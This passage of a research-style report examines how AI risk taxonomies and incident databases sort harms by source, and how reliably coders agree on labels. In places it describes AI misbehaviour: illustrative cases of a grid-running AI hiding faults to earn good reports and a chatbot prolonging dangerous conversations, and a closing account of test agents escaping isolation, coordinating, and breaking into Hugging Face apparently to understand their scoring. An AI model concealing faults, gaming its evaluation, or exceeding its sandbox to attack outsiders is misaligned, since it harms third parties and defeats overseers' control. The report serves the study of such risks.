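It is hard to say how much this matters, because writers choose a way of sorting to suit their subject. Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone has only one harm to list, so she sorts by source, while someone who studies hiring software knows roughly where the trouble comes from and sorts by harm to learn whom it hurts. None of these works ran a fair test, which would give two similar teams the same subject and ask one to sort by harm and the other by source.

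### The same headings, different omissions

The closest thing to such a test is *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), which keeps the headings fixed and changes who describes the risks. It compares the risks developers describe with those researchers describe and with harms that have happened.

To find out which risks developers report, the team downloaded 461,181 model cards in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. A model card is a page that describes a model and, ideally, its limits. Only 64,116 of the cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, mostly because the developer had left the template unchanged. Many of the rest were copies of one another. The team used GPT-4o, a language model, to extract the risks from the 2,672 cards with distinct risk sections, and had 2,863 risks after removing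 duplicates.

They took the researchers' view from an earlier version of the Repository, with 967 risks, and they took actual harms from 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of AI failures. They then sorted all three collections into the Repository's seven domains and, separately, into the areas of Weidinger's 2023 list.

Developers wrote mostly about technical matters such as bias, safety problems and the limits of their models. Researchers put more weight on governance, effects on society and the loss of human agency, which together account for fewer than 15% of the incidents. The developers' concerns account for over half. But Rao and colleagues also report that malicious use and misinformation make up the largest share of incidents, and that neither developers nor researchers say much about them. (These figures are compatible only if some incidents count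 under several headings, or if no single technical category is as large.)

Both sets of headings included malicious use, so a missing category can't explain the shortage of entries. Rao and colleagues suggest that such harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour, which is hard for researchers to anticipate and even harder for developers. In the pensioner's case, the developer who wrote the model card didn't know about the fraudster and may well have been thinking about accuracy scores.

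The incident figures depend on journalists, who report what has happened and what makes a good story, so a small share of incidents is weak evidence about future dangers such as loss of control. GPT-4o also did much of the sorting. When the team tested it, its labels matched the Repository's own in 83% of cases, and it erred most often when it assigned risks to malicious use, misinformation and AI system safety. The team regards many of these errors as defensible because the categories overlap, but the main finding depends on two of those three categories.

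Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh similarly compared research fields, finding 60 kinds of risk in the ethics papers, 56 in the safety papers, and several shared concerns, such as poor benchmarks and weak governance. One of the two authors assigned the categories from titles and abstracts, and nobody checked them independently, so the findings are less reliable than they sound. The study also compares communities rather than ways of sorting, since a safety paper may well describe a harm and an ethics paper may trace a cause.

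Papers that bring the two fields together also leave gaps. The study classes 59 papers as "critical bridging" because they engage closely with the other field and combine its concerns with their own. Nearly half of them discuss discrimination and related harms, but none works on making models robust against errors and attacks, compared with about a fifth of the papers that ignore the other field.

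Both fields also neglect what happens when AI systems interact. Of the 163 papers that the study did not class as disengaged, only six discuss whether systems that are safe individually are safe together. In the Repository, 7% of the works mention such risks. Slattery and colleagues describe an experiment with driving models, some trained on American conventions for making way for emergency vehicles and others on Indian ones. Although all of them were trying to clear a path, they blocked traffic in 77.5% of the scenarios.

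## Whether sources and harms can be crossed in one table

A cross-tabulation puts one classification in the rows of a table and another in the columns, and counts each item in the cell where its two labels meet. If the rows are harms and the columns are sources, a risk that everybody has overlooked appears as an empty cell, which is easier to notice than a missing heading. But a cell can also be empty because no risk could fit the definitions of both its row and its column, and the table alone won't show why a cell is empty.

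### What a useful table needs

The rows and columns need independent definitions, so that a reader can say what somebody lost without knowing how it happened. "Lost savings" works as a row, but "fraud" doesn't, because fraud requires an intent to deceive. A table that crosses fraud with misuse will show that fraud comes from misuse, which already follows from the definition of fraud.

This kind of overlap is easy to create by accident. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, coders record which of three layers each harm first arose in: the system's own behaviour, the way people use or encounter it, or wider systems such as the labour market. They record separately whether somebody misused the system. But if somebody turns a working system against a person, the rules assign the harm to the second layer, and the definition of misuse also covers the case, because it includes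 a system that worked as designed "but was turned to harm". A coder who assigns such a case to the second layer under this rule has therefore already decided that it was misuse. The overlap is only partial, because the second layer also includes harms without misuse, such as when people rely too heavily on a chatbot that they use exactly as its maker intended.

Each item should also go in only one cell, since double counting can make a cell look important just because coders applied its labels too freely. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) records one incident under several groups if it harmed them all, and uses the Jaccard index to show which groups appear together. The index is the number of incidents that harm both groups divided by the number that harm at least one of them. If 30 incidents harm women, 20 harm children and 10 of these harm both, the index is 10/40, or 0.25. This method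 is good for studying overlap, but it doesn't produce shares that add up to 100%.

Finally, knowing the harm shouldn't be enough to tell you the source. If every lost vote came from a mistake, labeling the source of a lost vote would add no information. That pattern would still be a valuable discovery if harms and sources were defined independently, but one sentence would be enough to report it. A table is also unnecessary if every harm has the same mix of sources, because the totals for each harm and each source would then be enough.

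### A grid of twelve cells

The grid below is an illustration with invented examples, not a published result. A harm belongs in the group row if people suffer it because of something they have in common, and in the society row if it damages something everybody relies on. Within each row, the harm stays the same and only the source changes.

| Harm | Misuse | Misalignment | Mistake | Structural risk |
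|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Individual:* a pensioner loses his savings | A fraudster has a chatbot write a letter in the style of his bank | A chatbot gives him tax advice that it internally registers as wrong | A chatbot gives him tax advice that a new law has made wrong | Every bank has replaced its clerks with chatbots, and he has nobody to ask |
| *Group:* members of a minority can't get mortgages | A lender orders a model that will reject them | A model marks applicants down for belonging to the minority | A model has no credit records from the country many of them came from | Every lender's model avoids the district where most of them live, so house prices fall and loans there become riskier |
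| *Society:* a country loses its electricity | Hackers use AI to attack the grid | The AI system that runs the grid hides faults, because its training rewarded good reports | The system overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance | Rival power companies all use AI to cut their spare capacity, and a hot day exceeds what is left |

Every cell has an example, so each of these three harms can come from any source in the table. But some cells were much harder to fill than others.

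The hardest cell to fill was structural harm to an individual. A structural cause changes how often something happens. If banks close their counters and the number of pensioners who lose money rises from 200 a year to 300, the closures plausibly explain the extra 100 losses, but nobody can identify those 100 people. Each loss also has a more immediate cause, such as a misunderstanding, and an investigator who looks at one case at a time will probably record that. *Whose Risks Count?* rules the cell out because its coders treat a harm as systemic if it exists only in aggregate.

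Misalignment is hard to identify in every row, because an outsider can't tell it from a mistake. Somebody who fills in the table from news reports will therefore tend to put both under "mistake", so a nearly empty misalignment column would be weak evidence that misalignment is rare.

The misuse column is easy to fill, but what belongs in it depends on how people define a cause. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI risks in India, counts a malicious deepfake as a design failure because the developer left out guardrails that would have prevented it. Its test is whether a new version of the AI system could conceivably reduce the risk. By that test, the fraudster's letter would also move to another column, since a better filter might have stopped it. *ASTRA* leaves out some intended harms, such as the planned use of autonomous weapons in war, because in those cases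 the system does what its designers wanted.

A real incident can involve more than one kind of harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 reported incidents that involved children. In one, students at a Spanish school used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into nude images, which then circulated in messaging groups. This is misuse, and the girls are individual victims, but the paper also records a harm to the population, the spread of toxic content. In another, armed police handcuffed an American student after a weapons detector mistook the student's bag of chips for a gun. The paper codes this as a loss of freedom for the individual and an erosion of due process for everybody.

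If each incident had only one row, a coder would have to choose between these harms. Jiao and colleagues avoid the choice by keeping two lists, so a reader can make one table for individual harms and another for harms to the population. As a result, they can't learn much from how often the two occur together. They report that harm to a child is frequently linked to harm at the population level, but their scheme requires a code at both levels in every case, which creates part of that link.

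The weapons detector case is also hard to assign to a column. The detector made an error, but the school also didn't have anyone check the alarm before armed police responded. The team's rule is to record the most immediate failure, which was the detector's unreliability, although they think the case was serious because of how the school handled the alarm.

A third case fits none of the four columns well. A fourteen-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot, and the team attributed his death to overreliance or a misleadingly human design. Nobody used the chatbot to hurt him, and whether the design was a mistake depends on what its makers knew about the danger. The same gap between misuse and mistake came up in the dispute over "accident".

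### Twenty-four rows and nine columns

The main published attempt to cross source and harm labels is a supplementary table by Slattery and colleagues. Its rows are the AI Risk Repository's 24 subdomains, and its columns are the nine combinations of entity (human, AI or other) and intent (intentional, unintentional or other). Each row shows how a subdomain's entries divide among the nine combinations. The team presents the table as a preliminary demonstration of what the database can do.

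In some rows, a single cell holds most of the entries. Of the entries on fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, 77% describe a human acting intentionally. For dangerous capabilities, 67% describe an AI system acting intentionally, and for unfair discrimination, 64% describe an AI system causing harm unintentionally. Across all labelled entries, about 23% describe a human acting intentionally and about 20% describe an AI system causing harm unintentionally.

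Other rows have no dominant cell. The largest cell in each holds 38% of the entries on overreliance, 35% of those on loss of human agency and 25% of those on inequality and job quality. Slattery and colleagues suggest that writers may disagree about the causes of such risks or describe them inconsistently, or that the risks themselves may be more complex than others.

### How to measure the spread

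The largest cell's share is a crude measure, because it ignores how the rest of the row divides. Entropy uses all nine cells. It is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over the cells, where *p* is each cell's share of the row. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If all the entries in a row were in one cell, the entropy would be 0, because anyone who knew the row would also know the column. If they were spread evenly over the nine cells, it would be log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

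These are the nine shares for the row on fraud and the row on loss of agency:

| Entity and intent | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Loss of human agency and autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Human, intentional | 77% | 7% |
| Human, unintentional | 0% | 15% |
| Human, other | 4% | 4% |
| AI, intentional | 0% | 4% |
| AI, unintentional | 1% | 11% |
| AI, other | 5% | 9% |
| Other, intentional | 5% | 2% |
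| Other, unintentional | 0% | 13% |
| Other, other | 8% | 35% |

In the fraud row, the 77% cell contributes 0.77 × log₂(1/0.77), or 0.29 bits. The five small cells contribute 0.98 bits and the empty cells contribute nothing, so the total is about 1.27 bits. In the row on loss of agency, the 35% cell contributes 0.53 bits and the other eight contribute 2.21, so the total is about 2.74 bits.

Raising 2 to the power of a row's entropy gives the number of equally likely cells that would be just as uncertain, which is 2.4 for fraud and 6.7 for loss of agency. The entropy for all the labelled entries together is about 2.9 bits, so learning that an entry concerns fraud removes more than half the uncertainty about its cause, while learning that it concerns loss of agency removes hardly any.

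However, a row can be spread out either because its risks have many causes or because writers didn't state the causes. The largest cell for loss of agency is "other, other", which includes vague entries. One can reduce this problem by keeping only the four cells with both a definite entity and a definite intent, rescaling them to 100% and recalculating the entropy, which then has a maximum of 2 bits. The entropies below don't appear in the paper but follow from its rounded percentages.

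| Subdomain | Largest of the nine cells | Entropy over nine cells (maximum 3.17) | Entropy over four definite cells (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Human, intentional (77%) | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Dangerous capabilities | AI, intentional (67%) | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Unfair discrimination | AI, unintentional (64%) | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | Human, unintentional (38%) | 2.7 | 1.2 |
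| Loss of human agency | Other, other (35%) | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Inequality and job quality | Human, intentional (25%) | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Overreliance and loss of agency looked equally spread out across all nine cells, but they differ across the four that specify both an entity and an intent. Nearly three quarters of the overreliance entries in those four cells describe a human who causes harm unintentionally, so much of the spread in that row came from entries that left the entity or intent unspecified. Loss of agency stays close to the maximum spread, so people who write about it seem to have several different causes in mind. That conclusion rests on only the 37% of its entries that specify both.

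### Patterns that follow from the definitions

The concentrated rows are less impressive than they look, because some of the headings name a cause. On the Repository's web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the domain that contains fraud is called "Malicious Actors" and covers "intentional misuse of AI systems by bad actors". That definition specifies both a human and an intention. It would be strange if most of the entries under it had landed anywhere else. False or misleading information has a similar problem. Its definition covers AI systems that "inadvertently" produce or spread such information, and 55% of its entries are labelled AI and unintentional. (About a tenth are labelled intentional, so the coders didn't follow the definition strictly.)

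Some headings also split one harm by its cause. The row for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm comes under malicious actors, and 75% of its entries are classed as caused intentionally by humans. The row for dangerous capabilities, which covers abilities that increase a system's potential to cause mass harm, comes under AI system safety, and 67% of its entries are classed as caused intentionally by AI.

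If these two rows had the same number of entries and were merged into a single row for mass harm, about 38% of the merged row would be human and intentional, and about 37% would be AI and intentional. The entropy would be about 2.1 bits, up from 1.4 and 1.5 in the separate rows. The original rows are concentrated largely because their headings are already partly based on source.

Unfair discrimination is better evidence of a real pattern. Its definition mentions unequal treatment by AI, which suggests that AI is the entity causing the harm, but it leaves open whether the harm is intended. Still, 78% of the entries are labelled unintentional and only 2% intentional, so writers on the subject evidently think of discrimination as mostly unintentional.

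The table has no column for structural risk. Competition and failed governance are rows instead, so the table can't show which harms they cause. In the competition row, 38% of the entries are labeled human and intentional, the same two labels as fraud.

The coding adds further uncertainty because usually one coder chose a single heading for each entry, even for risks that could go under several, such as AI-generated disinformation. If coders tended to choose "malicious actors" whenever a description mentioned a culprit, their choice of row would partly explain the pattern in the columns.

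Some rows are also very small. The percentages in the row on AI welfare are all 33%, which suggests it has only three entries. The entries aren't independent of one another either. Three of the 74 works are versions of Weidinger's list, so her teams' way of describing a risk can count three times.

The table, like the rest of the Repository, counts descriptions of risks rather than harms that have occurred, so the 77% for fraud doesn't measure how often AI-assisted fraud happens.

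### Tables made from incidents

Incident records partly avoid that last problem because they describe events. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from the news, uses the Repository's two kinds of label. Each incident gets one combination of entity, intent and timing, and one or more domains. Anyone could use it to repeat Slattery and colleagues' table with real events, although the headings would still include malicious actors. *RiskNet* also has only eight combinations of cause, with no "other", so an accident in which a person and a machine both failed has to be attributed to just one of them.

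No published study has a table with a row for each kind of harm, a column for each of the four sources, and definitions that keep harms and sources fully separate. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It analyses 499 reported incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. It sorts the harms into 41 kinds in 12 categories, based largely on Abercrombie's and Weidinger's lists. For the sources, it uses 14 "failure modes", which are ways a system, its makers, its users or the surrounding society can cause harm.

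Several categories of harm turned out to be strongly linked to one failure mode.

| Category of harm | Failure mode often linked to it | Typical incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Malicious use | Deepfakes that impersonate real people |
| Political and economic | Malicious use | False stories about politicians, voters or current events |
| Psychological | Malicious use | Pornographic images of people who didn't know about them |
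| Financial and business | Malicious use | Scams, fraud and extortion |
| Human rights and civil liberties | Hallucination (the AI states something false as fact) | Invented information in court |
| Privacy and security | Problematic data collection and use | Developers who gather personal data from the internet |
| Societal and cultural | Undisclosed or unwelcome use | AI images in place of artists' work; students who cheat |

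Unlike the Repository's fraud row, the row for financial harm doesn't imply a criminal. People can also lose money through bad advice, so the link between financial harm and malicious use is a finding about the incidents. The row for autonomy is less convincing because it includes "impersonation/identity theft", and people rarely impersonate somebody with a deepfake by accident.

The same difficulty affects the results about who gets hurt. Li and colleagues found that most incidents harmed people who hadn't used the AI system, usually through malicious or unwelcome use, while users suffered most often from hallucinations. This comes close to crossing victims with sources, as the grid does, and usefully shows that better factual accuracy would mainly protect users. But the study defines malicious use as using AI to facilitate harm "to others", so much of the first result follows from the definition.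 The result about hallucinations is more informative, because a chatbot's false statement could just as well injure a third party.

Li and colleagues recorded up to two harms and any number of failure modes for each incident, which breaks the rule of one cell per item. The totals for their four groups of failure modes add up to 540, although there were only 499 incidents. They had a good reason to record several failure modes, because a harm can depend on more than one. When a lawyer submits false information made up by a chatbot to a court, the harm requires both the chatbot's hallucination and the lawyer's failure to check its work. Jiao and colleagues allow only one failure mode, so their columns add up, but they would have to leave out either the chatbot's failure or the lawyer's.

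Jiao and colleagues' study is the other close candidate. They found that the harms to children were mostly psychological or concerned how other people depict and regard a child. These harms occurred more often alongside misuse, poor governance and unsuitable settings than alongside defects in the model. They report this as an association and make no claim about causes. Again, the two lists aren't entirely separate, because "over-reliance/dependency" is a harm and overreliance is also part of the name of a failure mode.

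Even with perfect definitions, a table would describe only the incidents it includes. Li and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI systems. Most of those incidents harmed the person using the system, and most weren't malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible, since it is easier to harm someone deliberately with a deepfake than with a faulty credit score. Differences in method may also matter, because the earlier team used language models to classify the incidents and Li's team did it by hand.

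Some of the harms in these tables may not have happened. When a report didn't make clear whether anybody had been hurt, Li's team assumed the worst. In one case, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and the coders assumed that the decision was wrong and that the user was seriously harmed. Jiao and colleagues instead flag such cases as plausible worst cases.

Incident records are weakest on structural risk. In the databases that Li and colleagues used, an incident is a single event, and under one database's definition it should also be sudden. Gradual harms, such as a generation's loss of critical thinking or the slow decline of a profession, don't fit that definition. Environmental harms were so rare in the collection that the team left them out of its comparison of harms and failure modes. A structural column made from such records would be nearly empty even if structural causes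 did more damage than the other three combined.

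## Whether people assign the same incident to the same category

If two coders would put the same incident in different columns, the numbers in all these tables depend partly on who assigned the labels. Researchers check this by having at least two people label the same incidents separately and measuring how well they agree.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents into "misuse" and "mistake". The simplest measure of their agreement is the share of incidents they label the same way.

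| | Second coder: misuse | Second coder: mistake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: misuse | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| First coder: mistake | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 70 of the 100 incidents, but they would agree on 50 by chance alone. The first coder chooses "misuse" 60% of the time and the second 50%, so by chance they would both choose it in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases. They would both choose "mistake" in another 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%.

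Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The formula, as given in *AiCEF* (2022), a paper on cybersecurity exercises, is

κ = (*p*₀ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*₀ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here it gives (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, so the coders achieved 40% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than luck.

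The correction for chance matters most when one label is very common. Suppose both coders choose "misuse" for 90 of the 100 incidents, and they agree on 85 cases of "misuse" and five of "mistake". Their raw agreement is 90%, but chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is only 0.44. Their raw agreement is much higher than the first pair's, but their kappa is hardly any higher.

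Agreement can be very high when the task is easy. For *AiCEF*, two people marked 24,594 terms in reports of cyber incidents as attacker, attack, victim or irrelevant, and reached a kappa of 0.98. Marking terms this way is much easier than working out why an AI system hurt somebody.

Some studies use Krippendorff's alpha instead, which also corrects for chance agreement but can handle more than two coders and missing labels. By Krippendorff's convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. Neither measure shows that the labels are right, because two coders who believe the same mistaken newspaper story can agree on the wrong label.

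### How "cause" became "entity"

The AI Risk Repository found early on that causes are hard to label. It had started from Yampolskiy's paths and classified his causes by intent and by whether they lay inside or outside the AI system. For example, the cause was internal if an AI became self-aware, but external if somebody had trained it on incomplete data.

Slattery and colleagues report that when three coders categorized a set of risks, they couldn't tell what "cause" covered, because it seemed to include intent and timing, which already had their own columns. The labels the coders had chosen mostly recorded who or what was acting, so the team replaced "cause" with "actor". They also moved "environmental" out of the intent column, because coders had used it only to indicate that nobody was acting.

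A second trial led the team to limit the answers to each question to two main options and an "other". Then an outside expert objected that the word "actor" blurred the difference between AI agents and AI tools, since a gun isn't an actor even though people use guns to kill. The team changed the word to "entity". They also rewrote the definitions of intent, which two coders had found too vague.

"Entity" is easier to apply than "cause", but it is narrower. A chatbot that gives false tax advice is the entity whether its developers trained it badly or the law changed last week. Even so, about a fifth of the labelled risks have "other" as their entity. For intent the share is about 30%, so the lists the team collected were least clear about whether anyone expected the harm.

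Nobody knows how consistently other people would apply these labels. Slattery and colleagues say they have not formally studied whether independent users can reliably categorise new risks, and they recommend such a study. Readers also can't calculate kappa, a measure of agreement between coders, from the Repository, because a single coder labelled each risk. The team reports agreement of 91% and 100% at two stages of its work, but this was agreement about which documents to include.

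### Separate labels for harm and cause

The AI Incident Database accepts reports of alleged harms and near misses involving AI. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, counted more than 750 incidents in it, based on over 3,000 reports. The database hosts several classifications, none of them official, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

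The main harm classification comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It separates tangible harm, which involves observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which people usually can't observe directly and which often depends on social norms. Coders also record whether the harm happened or only might happen.

*Goals, Methods, and Failures* (GMF) classifies the same incidents by technical cause. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes how a coder infers that cause from a news report. The coder first identifies the system's goal, such as translation, which is nearly always clear from the report. She then looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal, infers which technology the system probably used, and from that infers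 what probably went wrong.

The coder marks each label as "known" or "potential" and attaches the relevant passage and her reasoning. In the first 41 incidents, just over half of the labels were "potential". Each incident had an average of 1.2 goals but 3.78 technical causes, so a table that allowed one cause per incident would have discarded most of the causes. If an early label is wrong, later coders who look it up may repeat the error and so agree with one another on a wrong label.

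By 2024, coders had applied the CSET labels to 214 incidents and GMF to 188. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, say that nobody has applied any of the hosted classifications to the whole database. They don't regard having several classifications as a fault, because people use a classification of harms and a classification of causes to answer different questions.

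Paeth and colleagues give no agreement figure for either classification. They report that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced but didn't eliminate variation between people using the CSET labels, partly because coders bring their own cultural and personal experience. Intangible harms were especially hard to classify because coders often can't tell whether one occurred or only could have. Classifying causes has a more basic problem, because saying that an AI system caused a harm means that the harm wouldn't have happened without it, and sometimes nobody can find that out, even with access to the company's records.

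Coders can also disagree about what counts as a single incident. In the Netherlands, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of tax fraud against families who had claimed childcare benefits. Many of their children went into foster care, and the government later resigned. Paeth and colleagues can't say exactly when this incident began or ended, or whether to count it once or once for each family. Two coders who agree on the kind of harm could therefore report totals that differ by thousands of incidents.

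In another case, YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election. People would argue about the harm here, because it isn't clear that any single viewer was hurt, and a coder has to decide whether a more polarised public counts as harm.

### Labels from a language model

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents, which avoids the shortage of human coders. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced the method as a proof of concept, and the tracker's *How is AI harming us?* now covers 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The model processes the raw reports and assigns each incident the Repository's cause and domain labels, along with a severity score based on CSET's work. It also suggests possible causes.

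Using one program to apply the same instructions to every incident makes it easier to compare years. The tracker's timeline shows fraud, scams and targeted manipulation taking a growing share of reported incidents between 2021 and 2025, while the share attributed to weak or unreliable systems fell. But a program can be consistently wrong, and it has no more information about a company's intentions than the journalists who wrote the reports.

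The tracker's team therefore ran a pilot study, described in *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two experts independently classified ten incidents by severity, cause, domain and other features, and the team compared the classifications of eight language models with theirs. Ten incidents are enough to identify a model that classifies very badly but too few to rank good ones, since changing a single label moves the raw agreement by ten percentage points.

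Rao and colleagues' earlier test of GPT-4o covered only domain labels, so it provides little evidence about whether a model can identify causes. Its 83% agreement figure also isn't corrected for chance.

### Is harm easier to agree on?

The best direct comparison comes from the study of incidents involving children. Coders independently labelled a random sample of 150 incidents before settling their differences. Jiao and colleagues report an alpha of 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode.

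The harm labels were therefore somewhat more reliable, as people who sort by harm would expect. But the difference is only 0.06, it comes from one study of one kind of victim, and both figures are below the level needed for firm conclusions, so Jiao and colleagues treat every finding that depends on failure modes as provisional. Their coders had the most trouble distinguishing malicious use from merely improper use, and breaches of a setting's norms from breaches of formal rules.

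In the same study, however, the reports on 112 of the 1,331 incidents didn't support any category of harm to an individual child, while every incident was assigned a failure mode. A journalist may describe exactly how somebody misused an app without saying what happened to the child.

Cohen's kappa was 0.58 for the worst-case flags, which mark unconfirmed harms. This is lower than either alpha, although the two measures aren't strictly interchangeable. Naming a type of harm seems easier than deciding whether it occurred.

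A small test of a classification for AI security incidents points the other way. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three of the researchers tagged five incidents. Their tags overlapped with a mean Jaccard index of 0.71, where 1 would mean identical sets of tags. They disagreed most about harm. Two of the three had much less background in the subject than the third, so the researchers concluded that coders need guidelines. When ChatGPT did the tagging, its overlap with the human coders was only about 0.55.

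Five incidents are weaker evidence than 150, and the Jaccard index doesn't correct for chance agreement. Still, the test gives reason to doubt that anybody can label harm without training. A security engineer may see immediately how an attacker got in but not know how to classify what the victims lost.

Abercrombie's team wanted a harm list that the public could use, so its tests should be especially relevant. Between February and April 2024, volunteers made over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents in nine rounds. The team calculated alpha for each incident and expected the average to rise as the list improved, though never quite to 1. In its account of the tests, the team doesn't report the average or whether it rose.

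Even high agreement would have been hard to interpret. The volunteers were revising the categories as they used them, so their agreement could have come from clearer definitions or from learning one another's habits. Those habits wouldn't help someone filling in a complaint form for the first time, who would have only the definitions.

People agree much less when they have to judge how likely or severe a harm is. For *Farsight* (2024), a tool that helps developers anticipate harms from their products, seven raters assessed 895 possible harms on a four-point scale, with three raters for each harm. Their agreement averaged only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, even on a version of kappa that counts small disagreements less than large ones.

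| Study | What people labelled | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Category of harm | 150 incidents | α = 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Failure mode | 150 incidents | α = 0.67 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Whether to flag a worst case | 150 incidents | κ = 0.58 |
| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | Tags of all kinds | 5 incidents | Mean Jaccard index 0.71 |
| *Farsight* | Likelihood of harm | 895 possible harms | Mean κ = 0.14 |
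| *Farsight* | Severity of harm | 895 possible harms | Mean κ = 0.09 |

None of these studies tested whether people agree when they sort incidents by the four sources (misuse, misalignment, mistake and structural risk). Jiao's failure modes come closest, but they don't cover an AI system's knowledge or distinguish misalignment from mistake. Coders would probably disagree most about that distinction.

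### Three cases, labelled both ways

Some recent cases show where such disagreements come from. The labels below are illustrations. The first row uses broad kinds of harm, the second uses the four sources, and the last three use the Repository's questions about cause.

| | A suicide after conversations with a chatbot | Sexual images of real people | The break-in at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
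| Harm | Loss of life | Loss of dignity, or psychological harm | Harm to a business, or only a hazard |
| Source | Mistake, misalignment or structural risk | Misuse | Misalignment or mistake |
| Entity | AI, or other | Human | AI |
| Intent | Unintentional, or other | Intentional | Intentional |
| Timing | Post-deployment | Post-deployment | Pre-deployment, or other |

Several people, many of them teenagers, have killed themselves after confiding in chatbots, sometimes over thousands of messages. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that lawsuits over such deaths allege that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to mental health problems.

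People agree that a death is a harm, but they dispute how far the chatbot contributed to it and why. In the case of the fourteen-year-old, Jiao and colleagues chose "loss of life" as the harm. Besides overreliance or misleading design, they listed as a contributing failure that the chatbot didn't direct him to help when he showed signs of self-harm.

Other coders could reasonably choose another source, because the news reports would look the same whether the death was classed as a mistake, misalignment or structural. If the developers didn't foresee that a lonely teenager would become so attached to the product, the death resulted from a mistake. If a probe would show that the model detected the danger and continued the intimate conversation because its training had rewarded long ones, the death resulted from misalignment. A coder who blames competition for users' attention would call it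 structural.

The harm becomes less clear when one counts such incidents. Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know how often chatbots encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when American users seek support. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database and found two full matches for 2024, both suicides. Of the twelve found for 2025, only six concerned an individual's suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three others reported safety tests in which chatbots had given dangerous answers, and three combined many people's experiences into one entry.

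The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Most of that increase presumably comes from the combined entries, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. A coder who counts only identified people gets six for 2025, and one who also counts the safety tests, in which nobody was hurt, gets at least nine.

For sexual images of real people, the source is usually easier to label than the harm. Jiao and colleagues recorded malicious use as the source when the Spanish students made nude images of their classmates, and Li and colleagues often identified the same source for similar images. A coder could still argue that the students were thoughtless rather than malicious, or blame the company that allowed its app to generate nude images of children. The first objection depends on the distinction between improper and malicious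 use, which Jiao's coders found very hard to make.

The two studies classified the harm differently. Li and colleagues counted such images as psychological harm. Jiao and colleagues put them under representation and dignity, because the girls were hurt by how others saw them rather than by their own use of a system. Both choices are sensible, but a total for "psychological harm" would include the girls in the first study and not in the second.

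The Repository adds a third possibility by placing humiliating or sexual imagery under "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" and child sexual abuse material under "Exposure to toxic content". The first heading describes what the perpetrator did and the second describes what a viewer might see, but neither describes what happened to the person in the picture.

GMF records technical failures, but Paeth and colleagues point out that a deepfake can do harm without one. When a deepfake app works as its makers intended, the coder can tell who is responsible but has nothing to write under "failure cause".

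In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation the same month.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Between those dates, someone classifying the incident could have recorded the harm, a break-in at a company, but would have had to leave the source blank or guess that the attackers were human. Sorting by harm works best in cases like this, when the harm is known before the source.

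Once the agents were known to be responsible, the Repository's first question was easy to answer, but the others weren't. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to have acted mainly to understand how the test was scored. If so, the break-in was an expected result of pursuing a goal, which the Repository counts as intentional.

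The incident would also be misalignment if the agents knew, in the broad sense used by Shah and colleagues, that OpenAI hadn't intended them to attack an outside company. If they thought the company was part of the exercise, "mistake" would fit better. Different agents may have understood different things, and about 500 of them didn't take part, so a single label for "the AI" leaves out these differences. The people who ran the test could also have made mistakes.

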